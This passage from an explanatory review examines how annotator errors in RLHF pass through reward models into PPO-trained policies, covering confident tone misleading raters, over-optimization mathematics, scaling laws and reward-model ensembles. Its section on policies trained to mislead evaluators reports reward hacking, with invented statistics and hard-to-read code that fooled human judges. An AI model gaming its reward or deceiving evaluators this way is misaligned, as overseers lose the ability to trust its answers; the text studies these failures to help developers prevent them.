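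The answer key in that experiment was the majority view of 100 human annotators. A third of the pairs came from the group on which people disagreed most, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. Any mistake that most people made also became a correct answer in the key, so the experiment can't measure errors that humans share. Measuring those requires establishing the truth independently of the annotators.

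### Answers that sound right

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested one possible source of shared error, a confident tone. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. In some cases they gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative, and in others to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked errors in the 1,500 resulting answers. A second group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive the answers were.

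The researchers themselves annotated 300 examples for each type of error to estimate the true error rates. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding answers where the model refused the request.

| Instructed tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

For every ten errors the researchers found in cautious answers, the crowdworkers found about six. They found about two for every ten in ordinary answers and one for every ten in assertive answers. The two groups ranked the tones in opposite order of accuracy. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' marks would learn to score assertive answers as the most accurate, although the researchers found the most errors in them. The pattern was similar for faithfulness, where crowdworkers found that 2.6% of assertive answers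 misrepresented the request and the researchers found that 19.3% did.

The researchers' percentages are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones. These samples are too small to show that assertive answers generally contain more errors than ordinary ones. The gap between the two groups of annotators is much larger and harder to attribute to chance. But the researchers were checking their own hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their annotations aren't strictly unbiased. They were also experts in language models, not in the subjects of the answers.

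Another experiment in the paper suggests how tone could affect a judgment of fact. The team showed crowdworkers some answers next to the wrong prompt. This made the answers irrelevant but no less true, yet workers marked more factual errors in them. They seem to have formed a general impression first and let it guide the individual marks. In the same experiment, workers' agreement on factuality was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure, which the team considered good. Since workers marked factual errors in only about 6% of answers, they must have agreed mostly that answers had no factual errors.

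Combining the marks by majority, as the team did, can record fewer errors than a single worker would when errors are hard to spot. If each worker independently notices 30% of errors, a majority of three will record only 22% of them.

Assertive answers also received higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Better answers may simply sound more assured, so this doesn't prove that people reward confidence for its own sake. Hosking and colleagues also found that, at the same rated quality, answers from Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, were more assertive than those from Command 52B, which wasn't. They call this evidence preliminary, since the two models differed in many other ways.

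### Whether experts share these errors

Crowdworkers tend to rate too generously. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found that they generally overestimate how truthful statements are, and that the most confident workers were less accurate. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found a similar pattern for empathy, with crowdworkers giving higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 aspects. If the cause is a lack of knowledge, hiring domain experts should help.

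Physicians can miss errors too, though. Biro and colleagues (2025) had primary care physicians review AI-written replies to patients' messages, and some of the replies contained mistakes. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 participants, whom Medical Economics describes as most of the physicians in the study, failed to deal with the errors adequately. A majority vote would probably have let the mistakes through. But these physicians were editing drafts for patients, and might be more careful if their only task were to find errors.

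Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied what makes a wrong answer convincing to a specialist. They gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no source supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did.

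The physicians had good reason to trust the sources. The AI was right on 92.9% of questions where most physicians found a supporting source and on 65.8% of the others, and the physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the AI's help. But when a usually reliable rule of thumb fails, it can mislead many experts at once. A whole panel could accept an answer because it has a plausible but misleading citation, much as a confident tone seems to have swayed the crowdworkers.

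The comparison is limited because the physicians themselves judged whether the sources supported the AI's answer, and those already unsure of their own answer may have been more likely to see support. The cells are also small, and the physicians were taking advice rather than rating answers for a reward model.

There is also some evidence that experts overlook different things. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared how experts and language models appraised research papers on microbes and cancer. The models tended to name similar limitations, while the experts generally named different, complementary ones. If physicians' oversights are equally varied, a developer should collect every objection instead of taking a vote. Three physicians who each independently notice 30% of errors will together notice about 66%. This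 approach also collects false alarms, so someone would have to check the objections.

### What a policy learns from evaluators it can mislead

A policy could also create shared errors during training by learning to give kinds of wrong answers that most people accept. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by having people judge a policy's answers from before and after PPO training. In one task, the policy read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

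The team trained separate policies against three rewards. For the reading task, one reward model imitated people's judgments of such arguments, and another was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward depended only on whether the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The team chose this reward to imitate people in a pilot study, who had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own.

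For the reading task, 35 people recruited through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers. They had the passage in front of them and three minutes per question. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The false-positive rate in the table is how often evaluators accepted wrong answers to questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

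| Reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after the policy was trained, but the share of correct answers barely rose. In the first row, they did worse than a coin toss. Depending on the setup, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after training, though they put in no less effort. Majority voting stops helping once the false positive rate passes 50%. If evaluators independently accept 70% of wrong answers, a majority of three will accept about 78%.

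After training, the policy's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and contained more convincing invented evidence. One argument included made-up statistics on the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited the numbers as a reason to agree. The programs it wrote were also harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote.

The programming task also shows that the evaluators had similar weaknesses. Two evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other. Their verdicts correlated more closely with the crude two-test check (0.59) than with whether the program was correct (0.49), and training against that check produced programs that fooled the evaluators.

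In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the policy received only the first few hundred during training. GPT-4o judged that about 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage, so they couldn't assess whether an argument was true. The policy mostly had to guess and earned reward for sounding plausible, so it had little to learn except persuasion. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the policy learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time.

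They then repeated the experiment for the reward model trained on general preferences. This time they gave the reward model and the policy the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose with the reward during PPO, from 49% to 72% (36% to 70% in their appendix), whereas in the original study it had stayed at about 50%.

In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but brought back the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the missing text had kept the original policy from learning to answer correctly. But accuracy no longer fell as reward rose, even though the text was still missing. This contradicts their summary, in which they attribute all of the reward hacking (gaining reward without getting better at the task) to the missing information. A policy whose reward rises while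 its accuracy stays near chance could also mislead people.

Wen's team replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. According to Chandna and colleagues, the team said that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation, because people with little time can't check a long text either. The team also said that it never prompted or trained the policy to deceive anyone, and that common training software often shortens inputs. The first argument is reasonable for the reward model, since a hurried physician may not look up a source, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the policy, which would normally have it.

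The original study still shows that people can become worse at judging a policy's answers after the policy is trained with PPO on a reward that can't detect errors. When Wen's team rewarded correctness instead, the policy misled people much less often. But the study no longer gives a good estimate of the effect's size in ordinary RLHF, at least for the reading task.

Chandna and colleagues show that, in one setting, a policy with access to the relevant facts learned to answer correctly when the reward model could check those facts. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retest the other two rewards. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and answers were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The team would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

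For a medical project, the important question is whether the reward model can distinguish true answers from false ones. If it has learned physicians' mistaken belief about green mucus, giving it more text about the patient won't help, and PPO will make the policy more likely to repeat the belief.

### Raters who rely on the same AI

Raters may also make the same mistakes because they ask the same AI for help. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that companies working for OpenAI had dismissed contractors for using AI. OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document. Of the three current contractors Cox interviewed, two said that people had lost their jobs over AI use, and one saw it happen "all the time". Two of the three worked for Mercor, which describes its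 contractors as experts. Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models and that it removes anyone it catches doing so.

These accounts don't show how often raters use chatbots. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work, but they can't use detection software because their instructions forbid it as unreliable. If a rater asks a chatbot which answer is better and then clicks on that answer, there is no wording or punctuation for reviewers to inspect.

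Even if only a minority of raters copy an AI's judgments, they can reverse the reward model's preference. Suppose 70% of physicians who judge for themselves prefer the correct answer, but the AI prefers the wrong one. If 20% of raters copy the AI, the correct answer's share of votes falls to 56%, and its lead in the reward model's scores falls from 0.85 to 0.24. If 30% copy it, the share falls to 49% and the reward model scores the wrong answer higher. Raters who copy the same AI also look reliable because they agree with each other, so Dawid-Skene may give them extra weight, and a developer who removes raters for frequent disagreement may keep them.

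If the raters use different AI systems, the problem shrinks but doesn't go away. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In Kohli's panel, nine models from seven families still provided only about two independent votes.

Another contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes picked the worst one on purpose. Random choices add ordinary label noise. Deliberately bad choices favor worse answers, but a majority vote can outweigh one saboteur if the other raters judge for themselves.

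Many raters are shown AI suggestions as an approved part of the job, and these suggestions can also influence them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowdworkers' labels on a deliberately ambiguous task moved toward the AI's suggestions. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that annotators checking AI-written labels had a weak tendency to leave errors uncorrected, and that bonuses for good performance made no meaningful difference. Neither study tested domain experts.

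## How reward-model errors pass into a PPO-trained policy

During PPO, the policy learns whatever the reward model rewards. Views differ first on which errors survive this stage and which grow. Random mistakes should average out over a large dataset, while errors that annotators share should turn an occasional wrong answer into the usual one. The mathematics partly supports both expectations, and also implies that PPO can erase genuine disagreement among annotators.

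### Where KL-penalized training ends

Take one question with a fixed list of possible answers. Training maximizes the average reward, which is the score minus the KL penalty:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ].

Now define a particular policy,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y) / β ) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r(y) and putting the result into J(π) gives

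J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so the best possible policy is π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the same result and interprets the starting model as a prior belief and the scores as evidence that updates it.

For any two answers A and B, Z cancels:

π*(B) / π*(A) = [ π_ref(B) / π_ref(A) ] × exp( (r(B) − r(A)) / β ).

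The reward model's score for an answer is the true reward plus an error. PPO with a KL penalty approximates the policy that best trades off this score against staying close to the original model. If the reward model overrates one answer by e relative to another, that policy's odds of giving the first answer rather than the second are multiplied by exp(e/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. The same error therefore distorts the odds more when β is lower.

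Suppose the policy starts with a 90% chance of giving a correct, cautious answer and a 10% chance of giving a wrong, assertive one. The true rewards are 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one. The reward model also gives the correct answer 1, but it gives the wrong one 1.5, perhaps because it was trained on judgments from annotators who overlooked errors in assertive text.

| Reward used in training | β | Correct, cautious answer | Wrong, assertive answer |
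|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 90% | 10% |
| True reward | 0.5 | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| Reward model | 0.5 | 77% | 23% |
| Reward model | 0.1 | 6% | 94% |

If the error had been smaller and the wrong answer had scored 0.8, still far too high but below the correct answer's 1, its share would have fallen to 7% at a β of 0.5 and to 1.5% at a β of 0.1. Stronger optimization (a lower β) therefore reduces the harm from an error unless the error reverses the order of the answers, in which case it increases the harm.

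This supports the random-error view. By the label-flip formula given earlier, random errors on 20% of labels narrow a margin of 2.20 to 1.05. The narrowing hardly matters, because at a β of 0.1 a margin of 1.05 still multiplies the odds of the better answer by more than 30,000.

PPO can exaggerate a split in expert opinion. If 60% of physicians prefer one of two answers, a reward model fitted to their choices scores it higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Suppose the two answers were equally likely before training. With a KL penalty coefficient β of 1, the policy would give the majority's answer 60% of the time, reproducing the split. With a β of 0.1, it would give that answer 98% of the time. If the majority had pictured a healthy adult and the minority a patient with lung disease, nearly every patient would get the answer meant for a healthy adult.

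A mistake that 90% of physicians share gives the false answer a reward margin of 2.20. At a β of 0.1, that margin multiplies the odds of the false answer by 9^10, or about 3.5 billion.

### Why random errors can still do harm

Random noise in the rewards makes policy updates more variable but doesn't change their average direction, as long as each reward has new noise that averages zero. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) analyzes this case for REINFORCE, an older and simpler relative of PPO.

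Any errors that annotators' mistakes cause in a reward model stay fixed during PPO, because the network is frozen and gives the same answer the same score every time. If those mistakes raised an answer's score by 0.5, the score would be 0.5 too high every time that answer was sampled, so the error would not average out. Training then favors answers whose errors happen to be positive.

The effect grows with the number of answers tried. If n equally good answers have independent, normally distributed scoring errors, the average error of the highest-scoring answer, in standard deviations, is as follows:

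| Answers tried | Winner's average error | √(2 log n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The last column shows how fast the largest error grows when n is large. The errors average zero over all the answers, but not over the selected ones.

PPO tries few answers to any one question. In their reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work, Huang and colleagues trained on a million sampled summaries of about 117,000 posts, or roughly nine per post. A reward-model error that affects only one summary of one post will usually go unexploited, but errors tied to a habit of wording are much easier to exploit because the habit can appear in all million samples.

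Random slips can produce errors of this kind. If a thousand stock phrases had no effect on quality, and each appeared in only one of the two answers in 100 comparisons, the luckiest phrase would still be in the preferred answer about 66% of the time. A reward model that fit this rate would add about 0.67 to the score of any answer containing the phrase, which at a β of 0.1 multiplies the answer's odds by about 800. With 10,000 comparisons per phrase, the luckiest would win only 51.6% of the time and the multiplier would be about 2. More labels fix this problem, but a developer needs enough of them for each feature the policy could exploit, and expert labels are expensive.

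When answers also differ in true quality, picking the highest score selects for both quality and error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive how the gain divides. If true quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the real share of any gain in score is

quality variance / (quality variance + error variance).

For the KL-optimal policy, it follows that the true gain at a KL divergence of K is

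σ_q² √(2K) / √(σ_q² + σ_e²),

where σ_q and σ_e are the standard deviations of quality and error. Errors as large as the real differences between answers would cost the developer 29% of the possible gain. They would also make the score misleading, since only half of its rise would be real. But the policy would keep improving for as long as training continued.

### When the KL penalty fails

That reassuring result depends on how often very large errors occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) distinguish light-tailed errors, whose frequency falls at least exponentially with their size, from heavy-tailed ones, whose frequency falls more slowly. They prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit, provided quality itself has no upper limit. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can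 reach an arbitrarily high average score by very rarely giving an answer that the reward model vastly overrates, even if the policy stays extremely close to the starting model and is no better than it.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether reward-model errors are light-tailed or heavy-tailed by examining the scores that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The scores were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama was so unlikely to write it that producing it just 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

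The KL penalty guards effectively against gibberish but much less against fluent falsehoods, because it depends on how unlikely an answer was under the starting model, and language models often assign fairly high probability to false medical advice. In the example above, the starting model already gave the wrong, assertive answer one time in ten, so a policy that always gave that answer would have a KL divergence from it of only log(1/0.1), or about 2.3.

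Independence is the less plausible assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice. When errors favor bad answers, true quality can rise at first and then fall. Suppose a model can give the patient with a cold a vague answer, a correct one, or a rare one that is harmful but persuasive.

| | Vague | Correct | Harmful | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
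| True reward | 0 | 1 | −1 | | |
| Score | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | | |
| Share at the start | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Share at β = 0.5 | 54% | 45% | 1% | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Share at β = 0.2 | 5% | 85% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Share at β = 0.1 | 0% | 40% | 60% | 1.30 | −0.19 |

As β is lowered to 0.2, the policy mainly replaces vague answers with correct ones, a change the reward model scores correctly. Once few vague answers remain, most of the further gain in score comes from replacing correct answers with harmful ones. This is over-optimization, and it can't be detected from the score alone.

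As the penalty weakens, average true reward rises at a rate (per unit of 1/β) equal to

variance of true reward + covariance of true reward and error,

both measured over the answers the policy currently gives. Quality starts to fall when errors favor worse answers strongly enough to make this sum negative. Because the mix of answers changes during training, a reward model can be reliable on the starting model's answers and misleading on those of the trained policy.

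### What PPO adds to the ideal picture

PPO may stop well short of the ideal policy, because it learns only from answers that the policy actually samples. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show how this changes the effect of an error. In the simplest version of their model, an answer's logit (the number that determines its probability) grows at a rate of

probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score).

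At the start of the three-answer example, this is about 0.090 for the correct answer and 0.0014 for the harmful one. Training therefore pushes 64 times as strongly toward the correct answer, even though its score is lower. The policy should improve well before the harmful answer becomes common, and a developer who stops early may never see that happen.

Shang and colleagues conclude that some errors hardly matter, including errors on very improbable answers and errors on answers that score below the policy's average, unless one of those below-average answers is the best one. They also prove that an error can help. In one simulation, the best answer had a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. When the mediocre answer was much more common at the start, the policy concentrated on it and made almost no further progress. When the mediocre answer was wrongly given −1, the policy moved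 directly to the best one. Similarly, a generous score for a vague answer about colds could keep a policy from learning the precise one.

The proofs assume a single question, exact updates and a much simpler model than a real network. The team also trained four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, against each of 13 reward models. They used RLOO, another simple method related to PPO, and treated a separate reward model's scores as the true reward. Ordinary ranking accuracy poorly predicted which reward model would produce the best policy. An adjusted measure, which ignored misranked answers that scored below the policy's average, usually did better, but its correlation with the true improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A developer who chooses between two expert-trained reward models by their test accuracy may therefore choose the worse one for training.

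The value network can't correct the reward model's errors, since it learns to predict the same scores. Stiennon's team and Huang's team both started the value network as a copy of the reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the score as usually arriving only at the end of the answer, while the KL penalty applies to each token. The value network's running predictions then determine how much of the final score is credited to each token. If an assertive opening raises the predicted score, the opening gets credit even when the sentence is false.

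PPO's clipping slows the policy's movement but doesn't change which answers the reward model scores highest. Gao and colleagues found that PPO's built-in limit on step size seemed to produce less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty did, and they could not explain why.

Training also moves the policy's answers away from those used to train the reward model. If longer answers were consistently better in the training data because they contained more information, the reward model can learn to reward length itself, and the policy can then write answers far longer than any an annotator saw. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model agreed with labelers on 62% of comparisons between summaries from trained policies. People also find such pairs hard to compare, so the change in the policy's answers explains only part of the disagreement.

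### Errors that overrate an answer

An error that makes a false answer look good tends to do more damage than one that makes a true answer look bad. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) proves this for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks one. Let the reward model simply accept or reject each answer. If a share p of answers is correct, and the reward model accepts every correct answer and a share a of the wrong ones, then the chance of picking a correct answer approaches

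p / ( p + (1 − p)a )

as N grows. With half of the answers correct and a fifth of the wrong ones accepted, the limit is 83%. On a hard question with only a tenth of the answers correct, it is 36%, and extra samples don't help. A reward model that rejected half of the correct answers but accepted no wrong ones would only need more samples to find a correct one.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about PPO and factuality in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. In one experiment, they trained a policy on four-option multiple-choice questions, with a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a blind guess earned −1.75 on average. When declining to answer also earned −3, the policy increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. When declining earned 0, it increasingly declined. These rewards contained no errors, but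 experts who mark down every cautious answer would create the same incentive to guess.

The team then trained Llama 2 7B to write biographies and plot summaries. An automatic fact-checker, rather than human annotators, scored the answers used to train two reward models, adding 2 points for each true statement and subtracting 3 for each false one. The first reward model was trained on answers by GPT-3.5, which has broader knowledge than Llama 2, and it greatly overrated answers on unfamiliar subjects. The second was trained on Llama 2's own answers, which were mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects, and it avoided this mistake.

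| Training | True statements in biographies | True statements in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating reference texts | 47% | 45% |
| PPO with the first reward model | 53% | 54% |
| PPO with the second reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two PPO policies produced about the same number of true statements, but the second produced far fewer false ones. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the second reward model being more conservative. That model was also trained on answers more like the policy's own, which could explain part of the reduction.

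This overrating can occur even when experts label every claim correctly. A specialist may correctly approve a claim about a rare drug interaction that the reward model cannot check. If this happens often, the model can learn to give specific, unfamiliar claims high scores, and PPO will then reward the policy for inventing them.

### The summarization experiment of 2020

Stiennon and colleagues produced early evidence of over-optimization with human judges. They trained several policies with PPO against an earlier version of their reward model, varying β to change the strength of optimization. Trained labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written reference summaries of the same posts. Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, labelers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became anti-correlated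 with human preference.

This happened even though the reward model was useful on ordinary text. The final version came close to human performance at recognizing small improvements, but it was biased toward longer summaries. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the new version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

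The policies did learn to write longer summaries. After controlling for length, people preferred the policies' summaries to the references about five percentage points less often, though they still preferred the larger policy's summaries about 65% of the time. Part of that length effect may be legitimate, since a longer summary can cover more of the post. Also, the 62.6% figure comes from the final reward model, while the over-optimization curve comes from an earlier one, so length bias may not have driven the collapse.

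Huang and colleagues saw a more extreme failure when they rebuilt the pipeline. Two training runs with their smallest model (1 billion parameters) reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85. These runs earned higher total reward than the others, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5, the judge, preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. Some of the summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces. Over-optimization may not be the only explanation, because the 1-billion-parameter reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, compared with 73% and 77% for the larger reward models. By GPT-3.5's standard, the smallest reward models favored the worse summary more often than not, even before PPO began.

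### Scaling laws for over-optimization

Human judgments are too expensive for mapping the whole curve, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the labels and also served as the true reward. The team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices and optimized policies against them. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that the gold score followed

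best-of-n: d (a − b d)

PPO: d (a − b log d),

where a and b depend on the reward model. The best-of-n formula, which they had fitted to selections from up to 1,000 answers, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Under the PPO formula, the gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). If a is 1 and b falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from a KL divergence of 7.4 to one of 20, and the best achievable score rises from 1.36 to 1.79. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so developers could optimize against them further before the gold score fell. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy started with a higher gold score, gained less from optimization, and peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

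Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty did not change the quality the policy reached at a given distance from the starting model. It only made the policy settle sooner, much like stopping the run early. They warn that this could depend on their settings.

They link a mainly to selection on random noise and b to the reward model's failures on unfamiliar text. The well-behaved noise analyzed above could not have caused the decline, because under it the gold score would always rise with the score used in training. Their formula also implies that labeling the policy's new answers and retraining the reward model on them would reduce the failures on unfamiliar text but not the selection on noise.

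The 2022 laws did not establish how far a developer can optimize with a given amount of data. Aouad and colleagues addressed this in 2026 with the ceiling described earlier, under which the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Beyond a KL divergence of roughly that logarithm, further optimization brings no benefit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. With ten times as many comparisons, a developer can therefore usefully increase the KL divergence by only about 2.3 units.

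In the main test, a 70-billion-parameter reward model labeled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from those labels. The test replaced PPO with either picking the best of up to 8,192 answers or reweighting those answers by the formula for π*. The predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain. It fit clearly better than a curve proportional to the number of comparisons or to its square root, but for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fit about equally well.

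The team then added Bradley-Terry noise, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The curve still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation. This was more noise than most human datasets contain. Two annotators with that error rate would agree between 55% and 66% of the time, while the labelers in the summarization study agreed 72% of the time. The result supports the view that training can tolerate random error, but the good fit shows only that the gain kept growing in the same way, possibly from a lower level. Bradley-Terry noise also mostly reverses choices between answers of similar quality, where a wrong label does little harm.

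The changed labels also did not favor any particular kind of answer, whereas annotators who all liked an assertive tone would favor assertive answers. Neither set of scaling laws covers errors that all annotators share, because in both, the model that defined the true reward also supplied the labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people may choose answers that only appear to be what they want, and that their scaling curves leave out the over-optimization this would cause.

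## Whether more reliable labels produce better policies

The developer's goal is a policy that makes fewer false statements. Taking a majority vote of several physicians can make labels more reliable, but more reliable labels may not produce such a policy.

A direct test would group physicians' comparisons by how much they agreed on factuality and train a reward model on each group. It would then use PPO to train a policy against each reward model and have experts check the policies' answers. None of the studies below does all of these steps. Researchers have instead sorted trained labelers' comparisons by agreement, flipped labels at random, asked crowdworkers narrower questions, and compared reward models of different accuracy.

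### Choosing comparisons by agreement

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reused the comparisons that trained labelers and researchers had made for OpenAI's summarization study. Some pairs of summaries had many votes, including one pair with a 22-to-0 vote and another with an 11-to-11 split. They drew four training sets of 2,000 comparisons: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced mix, and one chosen at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons.

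The mixed set produced the most accurate reward model and the low-agreement set clearly the least accurate. The low-agreement result is expected, because the majority label is close to random when people split evenly. High-agreement labels are nearly always right, but Gooding and Mansoor argue that the better summary in such pairs is often obvious, so the reward model may learn only superficial differences. The test somewhat favored the mixed and random sets, because its comparisons were a random sample of easy and hard pairs.

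They then checked how closely each reward model's scores matched expert ratings of news summaries, using Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1.

| Training comparisons | Coherence | Consistency with the source | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Mixed | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

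The mixed set was best for coherence and relevance but poor for consistency, which here means faithfulness. The high-agreement set was best for faithfulness. However, the mixed set scored 0.35 on faithfulness and the random set scored 0.69, even though their spreads of agreement were similar. Chance therefore probably explains much of the variation in faithfulness scores, so the high-agreement set's result is weak evidence for selecting for agreement in a project about factual errors.

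Gooding and Mansoor trained a small T5 policy against each reward model and compared its summaries with reference summaries using ROUGE, which measures overlapping words. The mixed set gave the highest scores before the policies began to overfit, and the low-agreement set gave the lowest. The high-agreement set brought no improvement on two of the three versions of ROUGE. This fits the 2020 study, where dropping low-confidence labels didn't help either. But ROUGE is a poor measure of faithfulness. Its three versions correlated with the experts' consistency ratings at only 0.15 to 0.59, so the high-agreement policy could have been the most faithful of the four without scoring well.

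### Flipping labels on purpose

Random flips test the random-error view more cleanly because the researcher knows which labels are wrong. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators, as Gao and colleagues had done. The model labeled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and the team then flipped 25% of the labels. They chose this rate because human annotators often disagree about 25% of the time or more. But flipping 25% of the labels adds more error than 25% disagreement implies. Two annotators who each make 25% random errors disagree 37.5% of the time, and error rates of about 15% each would be enough to produce 25% disagreement.

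The team trained five reward models on the same labels, changing only the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. They compared three rules for combining the five scores, which were taking the mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The invented scores below show how the rules differ when one reward model badly overrates answer B.

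| | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Answer B | 0.6, 0.7, 0.5, 0.6, 3.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The mean would train the policy toward B, while the two conservative rules would train it toward A.

With flipped labels and a single reward model, preventing over-optimization in PPO required a KL coefficient of 0.2, and the policy lost much of its improvement. With either conservative rule for combining the five reward models' scores, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough, and quality did not noticeably suffer. Taking the mean of the scores was less effective at preventing over-optimization. During PPO, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5-fold under the mean but only about 20% under the variance penalty, so the policy trained on the mean was moving toward answers that only some of the reward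 models scored highly.

In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. The larger gain with flipped labels suggests that the flips had seriously hurt the single reward models, and that a developer can repair much of the damage without buying new labels.

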